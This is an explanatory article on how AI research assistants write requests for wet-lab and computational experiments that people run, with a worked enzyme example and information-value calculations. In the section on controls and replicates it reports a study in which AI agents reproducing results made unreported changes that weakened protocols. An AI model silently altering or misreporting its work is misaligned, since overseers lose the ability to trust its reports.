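# How AI research assistants should request experiments that humans must carry out

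## When does an AI research system need people to run its experiments?

An AI research assistant is an AI system that forms hypotheses and proposes experiments, whether or not it can run any of them itself. Most current ones are built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, and they produce proposals faster than anyone can test them. Some proposals need only a computer, but others need a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle physical, chemical or biological materials. For wet-lab experiments, the assistant usually depends on other people to do the work and fund it. A request is a proposal by an AI research assistant that people spend money, time or materials on a stated experiment. Laboratories can grant only a few requests, so they have to decide which ones.

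### The research cycle and the people in it

Empirical science runs in a cycle. A researcher forms a hypothesis, works out what it predicts, runs an experiment and uses the result to update their confidence in the hypothesis. The updated belief suggests the next experiment. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, holds that any break in this cycle turns an AI system back into a mere tool. Ross King led the work on Adam, a robot that completed the whole cycle by itself in the 2000s while studying yeast genetics.

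Most AI research assistants need people when they reach the experiment. A model can write a hypothesis in seconds, but testing it eventually means operating real instruments. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) describes this work as controlling conditions, taking measurements despite noise and calibration drift (an instrument's gradual shift away from correct readings), and repeating the trials, then repeating them again in other laboratories.

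The most obvious contribution people make is physical skill. *Automating the practice of science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) names four features that make a scientific task hard to automate: scattered or untrustworthy inputs, too many options to compute, demanding hardware, and a goal that nobody can state precisely. Bench work is hard to automate because of its hardware demands. Sensing and moving can be harder to automate than reasoning, an observation known as Moravec's paradox, and Musslick and colleagues give invasive brain recording as an example.

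Written protocols leave out much of this skill. King points to stock phrases such as "overnight", "washed thoroughly" and "using the standard procedure", whose meaning depends on what a field or a single laboratory takes for granted. People learn how thorough a wash must be by doing it many times, and a model that has only read about it may not know.

Experiments also depend on what the laboratory has available. The freezer may not hold another vial of the patient's cells, or another group may have the microscope until Thursday. When a pump leaks, somebody has to notice the leak, work out which of the day's measurements it spoiled, and fix the pump. King lists diagnosing and recovering from failed experiments among the milestones that automated laboratories still have to reach.

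Better robots would not supply the legal authority to run an experiment. In Britain, for instance, a person needs a personal licence to carry out regulated procedures on animals. A person would also still have to answer for an accident such as a solvent fire. King lists moral responsibility among the areas where human scientists remain superior, and he notes that people may keep even a very capable system under close supervision "for reasons of safety or law".

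### Four kinds of system

King separates four kinds of scientific AI, which overlap. The last column of the table follows from his definitions.

| Kind of system | What it does | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| AI scientific assistant | Supports particular activities, such as literature search or data analysis, under close human direction | People |
| Agentic scientific system | Plans and carries out multi-step research on a computer | People, if the research needs any |
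| Self-driving laboratory | Chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain, each result guiding the next choice | Robots, inside that domain |
| AI Scientist | Joins the whole cycle together, including the revision of theories, with a stated degree of autonomy | Robots where it has them, otherwise people |

The label "AI research assistant" refers to systems that propose experiments, and it doesn't correspond to any one of these classes. Many of King's scientific assistants only search or analyse and never propose an experiment, so they make no requests. Some self-driving laboratories tune a recipe without stating a hypothesis.

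How often a system has to ask depends less on its class than on how much autonomy people have given it. King grades autonomy from level 0, where AI is an ordinary computing tool, to level 5, where it identifies important problems and pursues them without human intervention in the discovery process. Requests are routine at level 2, where the system may propose hypotheses and experiments, but people select among them, carry information back and forth, and give approval.

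At level 3, the system chooses and runs its own experiments, but people fix the question and the set of permitted actions beforehand. It still has to ask people for what it cannot do within those limits, such as using a reagent the robot does not stock or taking a measurement that none of its instruments can make. At level 4, the system runs a research programme, but people still specify the goals, resources, ethical limits and review points. If it uses up its resources, it has to ask for more.

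The levels measure how much people intervene, not the quality of the research. King points out that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. He also thinks no existing system matches the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, because people still choose the domain and largely decide in advance which instruments, materials and actions a system may use.

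Two systems with similar names differ in whether they need people to run their experiments. Coscientist, which combines the language model GPT-4 with search and code execution, can send commands to laboratory equipment. Google's Co-Scientist produces biomedical hypotheses, and researchers decide which of them are worth testing (Thakur, 2026, *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*). A third system, Robin, also analyses the experimental data, but it too has no fully automated way to run the physical experiments.

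### Requester, reviewer, executor

Every request involves three roles. The requester is the AI research assistant that proposes the experiment. The reviewer is the person or model that judges the request before anyone approves or refuses it. The executor is the person, robot or program that carries out the experiment. In a small laboratory, one doctoral student may both review a request and execute it, but these are still separate jobs, and doing one well does not make up for mistakes in another.

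*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) similarly separates the quality of a proposal, its execution and the physical validation of the result. One of its examples is ChemAgents, a language-model system for chemistry that physically carried out six multistep tasks in which it made and characterised substances, and a seventh task in a new laboratory. These results are good evidence that it can execute prescribed work, but they don't independently confirm the products. Another example, BioDiscoveryAgent, chooses genes to perturb. Its benchmark scores those choices against existing datasets, so a high score is evidence about the quality of its proposals but doesn't show how a new experiment would turn out.

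A competent executor can also carry out a bad idea perfectly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that a system may follow the protocol, produce a valid measurement, draw a consistent conclusion "and still ask the wrong research question", or overlook another explanation. Nothing would look wrong at the bench, so it falls to the reviewer to catch the mistake before the money is spent.

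Conversely, a botched experiment can seem to count against a good hypothesis. King lists telling a failed theory from a failed experiment among the abilities that more autonomous systems will need. An AI research assistant can't easily do this if it sees only the final numbers. An executor who remembers that the incubator door was open can do it much more easily, which is a reason to let executors report more than the numbers.

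### Why a request is not a tool call

An AI agent, meaning a model that acts in steps towards a goal, does much of its work through tool calls, such as searching a database or running a script. A failed call typically takes seconds and costs a few cents, so the agent can read the output and try again. Habits that suit this kind of work, such as trying every plausible option, work very badly in a wet lab.

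In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), an interview study of scientists who do laboratory and field work, the barrier to using AI that participants mentioned most often was having to weigh the time it might save against the devastating consequences of an error in a physical set-up. One doctoral student in neuroscience said his laboratory takes six months to acquire and train rodents, and three months to build by hand the "drives", delicate devices that measure neural activity. The laboratory then surgically implants the drives, prepares a custom experimental set-up and runs the behavioural trials that produce data. A bad suggestion about the implant might not be noticed until those trials.

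Other participants depended on beamtime, rare and costly slots on shared laser systems. One said that people in his position are more comfortable trusting another person, given how important the data are. Another complained that ChatGPT's style "makes it sound like it is 100% correct". These interviews are evidence of what scientists fear and why. A ruined experiment can waste months of work, but the interviews do not measure how often AI advice ruins one.

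The dollar cost of a requested experiment reflects only part of what the experiment uses. It covers reagents and instrument fees. A technician's week or a slot on a shared machine also costs money, but it becomes unavailable to other projects too. Samples may be impossible to replace at any price.

Slow feedback is a problem in itself. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution at negligible cost, often immediately. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have done very well in those fields. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, and feedback is sparse and noisy. The assistant may have to keep making proposals for weeks before it learns whether the first was any good.

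Finally, some steps cannot be undone. An assay uses up the sample, and nobody can return an animal to its state before surgery. According to King, a wrong instruction sent to laboratory machinery can be worse than a false sentence because it may break an instrument, use up materials that are hard to replace or put somebody in danger. The care a request needs therefore depends on whether the step can be undone, as well as on its price. For example, a $50 test on the last vial deserves more thought than a $500 test on something the laboratory can reorder.

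An AI system may need to make requests of people for computational experiments as well as lab work. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an AI safety project in which AI agents designed and ran all the experiments themselves, without a wet lab, over 800 cumulative hours and with roughly $18,000 of computing. An agent that wants people to spend that much on a stated experiment is making a request, even if it can run the experiment itself.

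### Who decides what to study

Companies that build frontier AI are a useful test case because they have the strongest models and run most of their experiments on computers. If people still make the decisions there, the reason cannot be a lack of robots to do physical experiments.

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found in its *Frontier risk report* of May 2026 that the four AI developers it studied did not rely on agents to set research agendas or budgets.

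In September 2026, Reuters reported (in a story carried by KSL as *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*) that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March. Claude does not operate fully autonomously in any part of the work Anthropic measured.

AI has taken over much less of the choice of research direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, states that people still set the company's research priorities, choose which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text the company's coding agents produce. That share is weak evidence, since a decision to end a project can fit in one sentence, and both companies are reporting on themselves. Even so, neither account overturns what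 METR found.

Whether this should change depends partly on values. Musslick and colleagues argue that choosing a research question means weighing society's needs, which shift with human circumstances, so there is a case for always keeping people involved. Anthropic takes a more practical view: once Claude can run experiments, the question becomes "Which of these experiments is worth running?" Wet labs have always had to ask this because their experiments are expensive to run.

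### An enzyme that stops working

In a hypothetical case, a biochemist purifies an enzyme, and by the next morning it has lost its activity. An AI research assistant reads the laboratory's notes and identifies three possible causes, exactly one of which is correct.

The most likely cause, with probability 0.5, is a contaminating protease, an enzyme that cuts up other proteins, that slipped through the purification. Oxidation, the kind of chemical damage oxygen causes, has probability 0.3. Clumping, in which the enzyme's molecules stick together and stop working, has probability 0.2. Each cause needs a different remedy. The right remedy is worth $2,000 to the laboratory, and a wrong one is worth nothing.

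The assistant can request any of three tests. A gel separates proteins by size, so fragments left by a protease show up as extra bands. Light scattering detects clumps, because large particles in a solution scatter more light than small ones. Mass spectrometry measures the masses of molecules precisely, and in this example it identifies any of the three possible causes.

| Test | Cost | What the result settles |
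|---|---|---|
| Gel | $100 | Whether the cause is the protease; if not, oxidation and clumping both remain possible |
| Light scattering | $50 | Whether the cause is clumping; if not, the protease and oxidation both remain possible |
| Mass spectrometry | $600 | Which of the three causes is at work |

The laboratory can also skip the tests and go straight to a remedy. The example assumes that every test result is correct, which no real laboratory can count on.

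## What should a request for an experiment contain?

Suppose the AI research assistant in the enzyme example chooses the gel and writes, "Run a gel to check the enzyme for degradation." A technician could start within the hour, but would first have to decide which samples to load, what to compare them with and how much fragmentation counts as degradation. Those decisions determine what the laboratory learns from the $100 gel.

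A complete request settles them in advance. It also states the experiment's cost, its risks and the decision that depends on it, so that the reviewer can judge whether the experiment is worth doing.

### The question and the rival hypotheses

The request should ask only what the gel can settle, which is whether a protease cut up the enzyme overnight.

A request should list the rival hypotheses alongside the question, because an experiment can help distinguish between them only if they predict different results. If an enzyme has stopped working, repeating the activity assay would show no activity whether the cause was a protease, oxidation or clumping. An assistant that had mentioned only the protease could present that result as confirmation.

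Adam, the yeast robot described earlier, needed precise hypotheses because its software could not work with vague ones. *Representation of research hypotheses* (Soldatova and Rzhetsky, 2011) describes how Adam stored each hypothesis with its negation, such as that the gene YER152C encodes a certain enzyme and that it does not. Adam then worked out a measurable consequence, that adding lysine to the growth medium should affect yeast without the gene differently from ordinary yeast. A request likewise needs to translate a claim about causes into something the executor will see.

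### The intervention, the controls and the replicates

The intervention is what the executor deliberately changes, and a control is a comparison that shows what would have happened without that change. In each trial, Adam compared yeast lacking the gene with ordinary yeast, growing each with and without an added chemical such as lysine. If Adam had grown only the altered yeast with lysine, nobody could have interpreted the growth curve, because lysine might help any yeast grow.

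Replicates are repeats under the same conditions. A request should state how many to run and what to repeat, because "three replicates" is ambiguous. If the experiment tests whether an enzyme breaks down overnight in the fridge, the technician could load one tube into three lanes of a gel, which shows how consistently they load gels. They could also load three tubes that were stored separately overnight, which shows whether the enzyme breaks down each time.

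A written design also lets the reviewer check afterwards what the executor did. *Beyond Execution* (2026) examined AI agents on 30 tasks that involved reproducing scientific results on a computer. The most common failure was incomplete execution (53.3%), followed by unreported changes that weakened the protocol (20.0%). Checking that the program finished without an error would have caught neither. The paper proposes a file that lists which features of the design must not change, so that a checker can compare them with what the agent ran. A tired person may also drop a control without reporting it, so the same comparison makes sense for human executors.

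### What an incomplete instruction costs

In *Designing Informative Actions*, Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to measure how much it matters when the executor has to fill in the design. They generated 30 research states, each describing a Transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) with six components, any of which might explain an improvement in its performance. An AI model received partial results, a probability for each explanation and a budget of 4, 6 or 8 units. It could propose removing components to see whether the improvement disappeared, and repeating the test with different random seeds as replicates. Any combination of the six removals with 2 to 12 seeds was allowed, giving 693 possible designs.

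Each design has a cost:

C = 1 + 0.6 × interventions + 0.35 × replicates

The interventions are the components removed, and the replicates are the seeds for each condition. Removing all six components with nine seeds uses 1 + 3.6 + 3.15 = 7.75 units, which fits a budget of 8 but not 6.

An incomplete instruction admits several designs, which Arxidin and colleagues call its reading set. If the model only names an action, a fixed program standing in for the executor considers four designs. It may remove one, two or four components with two seeds, which uses 2.3, 2.9 or 4.1 units, or one component with four seeds, which uses 3.0 units. Removing four components would therefore exceed a budget of 4 units.

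Each affordable design's score is its expected information gain (how much it should reduce uncertainty about the six explanations, on average) divided by its cost. An unaffordable design scores zero. The instruction's score is the average design score over its reading set, as a percentage of the best affordable design's score. A complete instruction has only one reading, so the executor's habits cannot change its score.

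The researchers tested four request formats on two families of models, each at two settings of reasoning effort. The table averages the two settings.

| What the model had to supply | DeepSeek | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Name of an action, with a reason | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Target component, with a justification | 25.4% | 25.1% |
| Complete design: target, interventions, replicates and success criterion | 75.6% | 57.2% |
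| Complete design plus a prediction | 74.8% | 53.5% |

Scores rose from about 13% to 76% for DeepSeek and 57% for Qwen, but part of the gain reflects the simulated executor's poor defaults. A complete design picked at random from those within budget would score 44.3%, which accounts for about half of DeepSeek's gain and most of Qwen's. The models' own choices account for the rest. A good technician might fill gaps in a request better than the program did, in which case a complete request would help less.

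A complete request can also specify a mediocre experiment. In one state with a budget of 8, DeepSeek asked to remove two components with eight seeds and scored 55.5%. When the format included a prediction, it asked to remove all six with nine seeds and scored 94.3%.

A request needs to put the experiment's details where the executor will use them, which is a good reason to prefer labelled fields to a persuasive paragraph. Length alone did not help. When DeepSeek wrote a longer reason that discussed interventions and replicates, but the executor still read only the action's name, the score stayed at about 13%. A complete design on a single line scored 75% to 78%, as well as the full format did.

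Adding a prediction did not consistently improve scores further. Average scores fell by 0.8 points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for Qwen, but neither difference was statistically significant. The scoring ignored the prediction's content, so the study could only show whether writing a prediction leads a model to design a better experiment. It did not test the main reason to record a prediction, which is to check it later.

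Arxidin and colleagues also compared their measure with human judgement. They built 60 scenarios from 29 published papers, each with four candidate requests, and asked 18 people who reported graduate research experience to choose between pairs of requests. The human rankings had an average correlation of 0.733 with information per unit of cost, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is fairly weak support for the measure, because all 18 sessions took place one after another on the same device, and 12 of them took less than ten minutes for 60 comparisons, including attention checks, or under ten seconds each on average.

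Nobody ran any of the proposed experiments, so the study cannot show that complete requests lead to more discoveries. The simulation also assumes that one of the six explanations is right, which a real laboratory can't know. Its cost rule adds the number of interventions to the number of replicates, but in most real experiments the two multiply because each intervention needs its own replicates. The exact percentages therefore won't carry over to a wet lab, but a technician there who receives an incomplete design will still have to make up the missing parts.

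### The threshold for success and the registered prediction

If the request has no threshold, people will choose one after seeing the gel. Someone who already believed in a protease could then take a faint band of fragments as proof of it.

The threshold should also fit the size of the effect that needs explaining. If the enzyme has lost 95% of its activity, a trace of fragments shows that some protease is present but does not explain the loss. A better threshold would require at least half of the intact enzyme to have disappeared. The request should also specify what counts as a failed experiment, or a botched gel may be mistaken for a negative result.

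A registered prediction is a stated outcome, with a threshold and a probability, that the laboratory records before the experiment runs. Without one, the assistant can explain any result afterwards, and nobody can check whether its 70% predictions come true 70% of the time. (A later section covers how to score predictions.) *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research* (King, Liakata and colleagues, 2011) lists expected results among the most essential information about an automated investigation, along with the design strategy and the plate layout, which shows which sample goes in which well.

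### Costs, hazards and cheaper checks

A request should list staff hours, instrument time and samples separately, alongside the dollar total, because the total doesn't show everything an experiment uses. If the AI doesn't mention that a test will use up the last vial of a sample, the laboratory may not find out until someone needs it for something else.

A request should list hazards, because the reviewer may need to involve a safety officer and the executor needs to know about them before starting work. It should list irreversible steps separately and state the last point at which the executor can still stop.

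The request should also list the cheaper checks that the assistant or the laboratory has already tried, with their results. If an enzyme shows no activity, an obvious check is to repeat the activity assay with fresh reagents. Without that check, the laboratory could spend $100 on a gel when the only problem was a degraded assay reagent.

For some experiments, simulation is another check that takes little effort. King notes that it can rule out impossible protocols, estimate outcomes and show which measurements would be informative before anyone touches the equipment. It cannot reveal a phenomenon that the model leaves out, so a successful simulation justifies going on to the next check but does not replace the experiment.

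### The decision, and the case for not running it

The request should match each possible result, including a negative one, to an action, because some experiments would satisfy curiosity without changing what anyone does. If the biochemist would add protease inhibitors (chemicals that block proteases) whatever the gel showed, running the gel would waste $100. The next section turns this idea into a calculation.

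The assistant should also give the strongest argument for refusing its own request. It has usually considered more alternatives than the reviewer, who may not think of a cheaper experiment if the request describes only the chosen one. Because an assistant can raise a weak objection and then rebut it, the reviewer should treat this field only as a starting point for finding problems, and look harder if the entry is empty or trivial.

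### When the assistant should ask first

Sometimes the assistant can't fill in a field because the people it works for never told it what they wanted. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that writes protocols for automated laboratories. Given a one-sentence request to optimise crystallisation on a platform that purifies drugs, the agent chose to maximise yield alone, whereas the platform's own procedure also optimises purity and the rejection of impurities.

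When the researchers gave the agent a tool for asking questions, it asked about the objectives, which nobody had specified. Across their tests, the main source of errors was the agent making assumptions when it could have asked.

An older method, KnowNo (Ren and colleagues, 2023), gives a robot a rule for deciding when to ask what an instruction means. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) explains how it works. A language model lists several actions that the instruction might mean and gives each a likelihood. KnowNo then applies conformal prediction, a statistical method for choosing a set of answers that contains the right one with a given probability, say 90%. It sets the cut-off using practice instructions whose correct answers are known. The robot acts if only one action passes the cut-off and asks if several do.

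For example, "load the enzyme sample" might mean the tube from the fridge or the one from the freezer, so the robot would ask which. The guarantee depends on new instructions resembling the practice ones, which is hard to count on in research.

Newer work addresses two other weaknesses of KnowNo. First, requiring a higher probability makes the sets larger, so KnowNo asks more questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets while keeping the guarantee. Second, KnowNo assumes that people always answer correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation* chooses questions by how much the answer would narrow the options and how easily a person can answer.

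Current models often recognise an ambiguity without asking about it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that the same model can show quite different awareness of ambiguity depending on whether it is told to analyse a question or answer it. Giving models retrieved documents made them less likely to ask, which is a problem for research assistants because they usually have many papers to hand.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who left some of their requirements unstated. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked across the benchmark, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, and 53% concerned one the user had already given.

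Asking doesn't always help, either. In one typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant, and all four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024. A better question would have listed the available years. An assistant asking about samples should likewise list what is in the freezer. Asking too many questions is also a fault. HiL-Bench, a benchmark described in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), penalises unnecessary questions as well as missed ones.

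KnowNo's idea also suggests a test for a finished request. The laboratory can give the request to two people, or two different models, and have each write down exactly what they would do. If the answers differ, the request is missing something.

### Errors in AI-written protocols

Even a request with every field filled in may contain a faulty protocol (the step-by-step instructions for the experiment). *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) checked 100 reconstructions that ten AI systems made of DNA- and RNA-sequencing protocols. Of these, 88 lacked information that the systems could have recovered, and 77 contained unsupported additions. Both figures are based on differences from a reference version, and some differences may be harmless.

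*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes such errors in a system that writes procedures for a chemistry robot. The system sometimes left out heating, stirring or putting caps on vials, and it also miscalculated volumes. Some of the models treated a 1% solution as if it were the pure chemical, which would leave a vial with about a hundredth of the intended amount. The system used two old models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and o3-mini, which is a reasoning model, made far fewer errors of this kind.

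More recent models still have trouble turning a plausible plan into code a robot can run. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on converting protocols into robot code for 294 tasks. General-purpose models scored 77 to 86 out of 100 for quality, but the best of them passed the executability check only 35% of the time. The researchers' own system, ProtoPilot, which checks its work at each stage, passed 96.6% of the time.

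A human would do better with the weaker protocols than you would expect from these numbers, because the check also covers programming syntax and the limits of particular machines. A protocol that passes the check can still fail. ProtoPilot's protocol for assembling DNA failed at two steps in the laboratory before a revised version worked. A request for an unfamiliar procedure should allow for at least one failed run.

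One safeguard is to have another model check the protocol. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting one defect in each of 2,000 sound protocols. When the defect was a deleted step, GPT-5.6 Sol identified it in 79.6% of cases, but its repairs scored only 39 out of 100. When the defect was a vague instruction, such as "add an appropriate amount of buffer" in place of 500 microlitres, it identified the problem in 48.2% of cases and its repairs scored 26.8. Claude Opus 5 did about as well. Vague instructions are hard to repair because the right amount may not appear anywhere in the text. LabCompiler leaves an ambiguity for a person to resolve when the available evidence can't settle it.

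False alarms are a problem too. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6-luna flagged 75% of protocols with planted errors but also 43% of sound ones. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 76% and 50%. Reviewers would soon learn to ignore a checker that flags half of all sound protocols. A small model trained for the job flagged 80% of the faulty protocols and 9% of the sound ones, although its training included errors built the same way as those in the test.

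It therefore makes sense to show the executor where each step came from, so that they can concentrate on the unconfirmed steps, where a model is most likely to have made something up. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), a system that writes and adapts biology protocols, separates known from unconfirmed information and links its steps to sources. It also runs fixed checks for missing, repeated or reordered steps, and a person reviews the protocol before laboratory use.

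### Wording

The whole request should also separate observations, such as "activity fell by 95% overnight", from hypotheses, such as "a protease got into the sample". If the assistant combines them into "protease contamination destroyed the enzyme overnight", a busy reviewer may accept the guess along with the measurement.

The assistant should state its uncertainty as a probability, even when "0.5" sounds less impressive than "a strong possibility". One reader may take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%, and nobody can score such a word against the result afterwards.

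A request should mention any real deadline, with the date and the reason, such as "the samples expire on Friday". It should leave out the word "urgent", which adds nothing once the deadline is given, and praise for the laboratory's expertise, which is irrelevant to whether the experiment is worth running. A later section examines whether such wording sways reviewers.

### A vague request and a complete one

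A vague request for the gel might read:

> The enzyme has suffered critical degradation, and we urgently need a gel to confirm it. With your team's outstanding expertise, this quick, inexpensive test will likely give valuable insight into the enzyme's stability and guide our next steps.

The request presents degradation as a fact before anyone has tested for it. It also doesn't specify the type of gel. One technician might run a denaturing gel, which unfolds the proteins, and look for fragments. Another might run a native gel, which keeps proteins folded and can reveal clumps, and so test a different hypothesis.

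The complete version below uses invented laboratory details, and its $100 cost includes the technician's time.

| Field | Request |
|---|---|
| Question | Did a protease cut up the enzyme between purification and the next morning? |
| Rival hypotheses | Protease 0.5; oxidation 0.3; clumping 0.2. |
| Observations | Activity fell by 95% overnight at 4 °C. Tubes frozen straight after purification are still active. The notes list no protease inhibitor in the final buffer. |
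| Design | One denaturing gel with 5 micrograms of enzyme per lane. Load three tubes stored separately overnight, three frozen tubes as controls, and one tube treated with trypsin, a known protease, to confirm that fragments would be visible. Add a size marker. |
| Threshold | Positive if, in at least two overnight tubes, the intact enzyme's band is no more than half as strong as in the frozen tubes and fragments appear below it. Otherwise negative. The gel has failed if the frozen tubes show fragments or the trypsin tube does not. |
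| Registered prediction | Positive, with probability 0.5. |
| Full cost | $100: $25 for materials and $75 for 1.5 hours of a technician's time. Uses 35 micrograms of the remaining 2 milligrams of enzyme, and three of the eight frozen tubes. Result in about four hours. |
| Hazards and irreversible steps | Electric current and tubes heated to 95 °C. Use a ready-made gel to avoid handling liquid acrylamide, which is toxic to nerves. Thawed tubes cannot go back into storage, so thaw them last. |
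| Cheaper checks tried | Repeating the activity assay with fresh reagents gave the same result. |
| Decision | Positive: add protease inhibitors to the next purification. Negative: request light scattering ($50) to tell oxidation from clumping. Failed: review before repeating. |
| Case for not running it | The laboratory could add inhibitors without a test, since a protease is the likeliest cause. A negative gel would leave two causes open, whereas mass spectrometry ($600) would identify the cause in one step. |

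## How can the value of an experiment be estimated before it is run?

The complete request lists the gel's cost as $100, but the reviewer also needs to know what the result would be worth. Two standard measures estimate this. Expected information gain is how much an experiment should reduce uncertainty about the competing hypotheses, on average. Value of information is how much running the experiment first should improve the outcome of a later decision. The two measures can rank the same tests differently, as they do in the enzyme example.

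### Expected information gain

The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon developed in the 1940s. For a list of hypotheses h with probabilities p(h), the entropy H is:

H = −Σ p(h) × log₂ p(h)

The symbol Σ means the sum over all the hypotheses, and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, which gives the entropy in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. For the enzyme, with probabilities of 0.5 for a protease, 0.3 for oxidation and 0.2 for clumping, the entropy is 1.49 bits (0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46, with each term rounded).

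The expected information gain (EIG) of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards:

EIG = H − Σ P(o) × H(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, P(o) is its probability, H(o) is the entropy that would remain after seeing it, and Σ denotes a sum over the outcomes. Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956, as Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) note in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*.

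The gel has a 0.5 chance of showing fragments, which would settle the question and leave zero entropy. If it shows none, oxidation and clumping remain, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 (rescaled to sum to 1) and an entropy of 0.97 bits. The expected entropy after the gel is therefore half of 0.97, or 0.49 bits, down from 1.49 bits before it, so the expected information gain is 1.00 bit.

Light scattering finds clumps one time in five. The rest of the time, it leaves a probability of 0.625 for the protease and 0.375 for oxidation, or 0.95 bits of uncertainty. Its expected gain is 1.49 − 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.72 bits. Mass spectrometry always identifies the cause, so it gains the full 1.49 bits.

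An equivalent formula takes the uncertainty about the outcome and subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the true hypothesis were known. The subtraction matters because a result can be hard to predict without being informative. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of trying to learn a person's taste in films by asking about ice cream. The answer is hard to guess but has nothing to do with films. An assay that reads high or low at random is uninformative for the same reason.

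Errors reduce the information a test provides. If the gel gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever cause was the true one, it would provide 0.53 bits instead of 1.00. Replicates can recover some of the lost information. In the simulation by Arxidin and colleagues, which scored requests to remove components from a neural network, measurement noise shrinks with the square root of the number of replicates, so halving the noise takes four times as many replicates.

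### The value of information

Bits measure how much the laboratory would learn, regardless of what it plans to do next. In *Reflections on information and information value*, Sheridan (1995) contrasts Shannon's measure with Ronald Howard's 1966 definition of the value of information: the difference between what someone can gain by acting with the information and without it.

Suppose action a would be worth U(a, h) if hypothesis h were true. The best the laboratory can expect from acting now is:

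V = max over a of Σ p(h) × U(a, h)

For each action, the formula multiplies its worth under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Let V(o) be the same quantity recalculated with the probabilities that would hold after outcome o. The value of information (VOI) is then:

VOI = Σ P(o) × V(o) − V

An experiment's net value is its value of information (VOI) minus its cost. VOI has several definitions. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* credits Robert Schlaifer (1959) with defining it in expected money, Howard Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) with defining it in expected utility, which allows for a dislike of risk, and Ronald Howard (1967) with defining it as the most that someone should pay for the information. These definitions give the same value if the laboratory values every dollar equally,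 as the enzyme example assumes.

Without a test, the biochemist's best choice is the remedy for a protease. It works with probability 0.5 and the right remedy is worth $2,000, so acting now has an expected value of $1,000.

If the gel shows fragments, the biochemist uses the same remedy and is sure to gain $2,000. If it doesn't, the best choice is the remedy for oxidation, which works with probability 0.6 and so is worth $1,200 on average. The average of the two amounts is $1,600, so the gel is worth $600.

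A shorter calculation shows where the $600 comes from. The gel changes what the biochemist does only when there are no fragments, which has probability 0.5, and the new remedy then works with probability 0.6, so the gel is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $600. Light scattering changes the remedy only when it finds clumps, so it is worth 0.2 × $2,000 = $400. Mass spectrometry changes the remedy whenever the cause is not a protease, so it is worth 0.5 × $2,000 = $1,000.

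| Test | Information gain (bits) | Bits per $100 | Value of information | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gel | 1.00 | 1.00 | $600 | $100 | $500 |
| Light scattering | 0.72 | 1.44 | $400 | $50 | $350 |
| Mass spectrometry | 1.49 | 0.25 | $1,000 | $600 | $400 |

Mass spectrometry gives the most information, light scattering gives the most information per dollar, and the gel has the highest net value. If the laboratory can run only one test and wants to make the most money from it, it should run the gel. Arxidin and colleagues score requests by information per unit of cost. Under that rule, the laboratory would choose light scattering and be $150 worse off on average.

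The $1,000 value of mass spectrometry is also the most that any test of these three hypotheses can be worth, because no test can do better than identify the cause every time. When exactly one remedy works for each cause, a reviewer can find this ceiling in seconds by multiplying the value of the right remedy by the probability that the most likely hypothesis is wrong. The reviewer can then reject any request that costs more than the ceiling without further calculation.

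Errors also reduce a test's value. If the gel were wrong 10% of the time, it would be worth $440, or $340 net. If the other two tests stayed perfect, the gel would drop from first place to last. The table also treats each test as the only one the laboratory will run. The next section covers sequences of tests, delay, and the errors that arise when people pick the highest of many estimates.

### Information that changes nothing

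An experiment has value for a decision only if at least one of its possible results would change that decision. *From Answers to Policies* (2026), which describes an AI system that investigates the causes of failures, notes that an observation can narrow the list of mechanisms without changing the repair.

Suppose the gel has shown that a protease is responsible, and four proteases are equally likely. A test that identified which one would provide 2 bits of information, more than any test in the table. But if one mixture of inhibitors blocks all four, the biochemist would add that mixture whichever protease was responsible, so the test would have no value.

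A weak test of the original question can also provide information without changing the decision. Someone could hold the tube up to the light for free. Suppose 90% of tubes with clumped enzyme look cloudy, but so do 40% of tubes in which something else went wrong. A cloudy tube would raise the probability of clumping from 0.2 to 0.36, but a protease would still be more likely, at 0.4. A clear tube would raise the probability of a protease to 0.6. Looking at the tube gains 0.13 bits of information, but the biochemist adds inhibitors either way.

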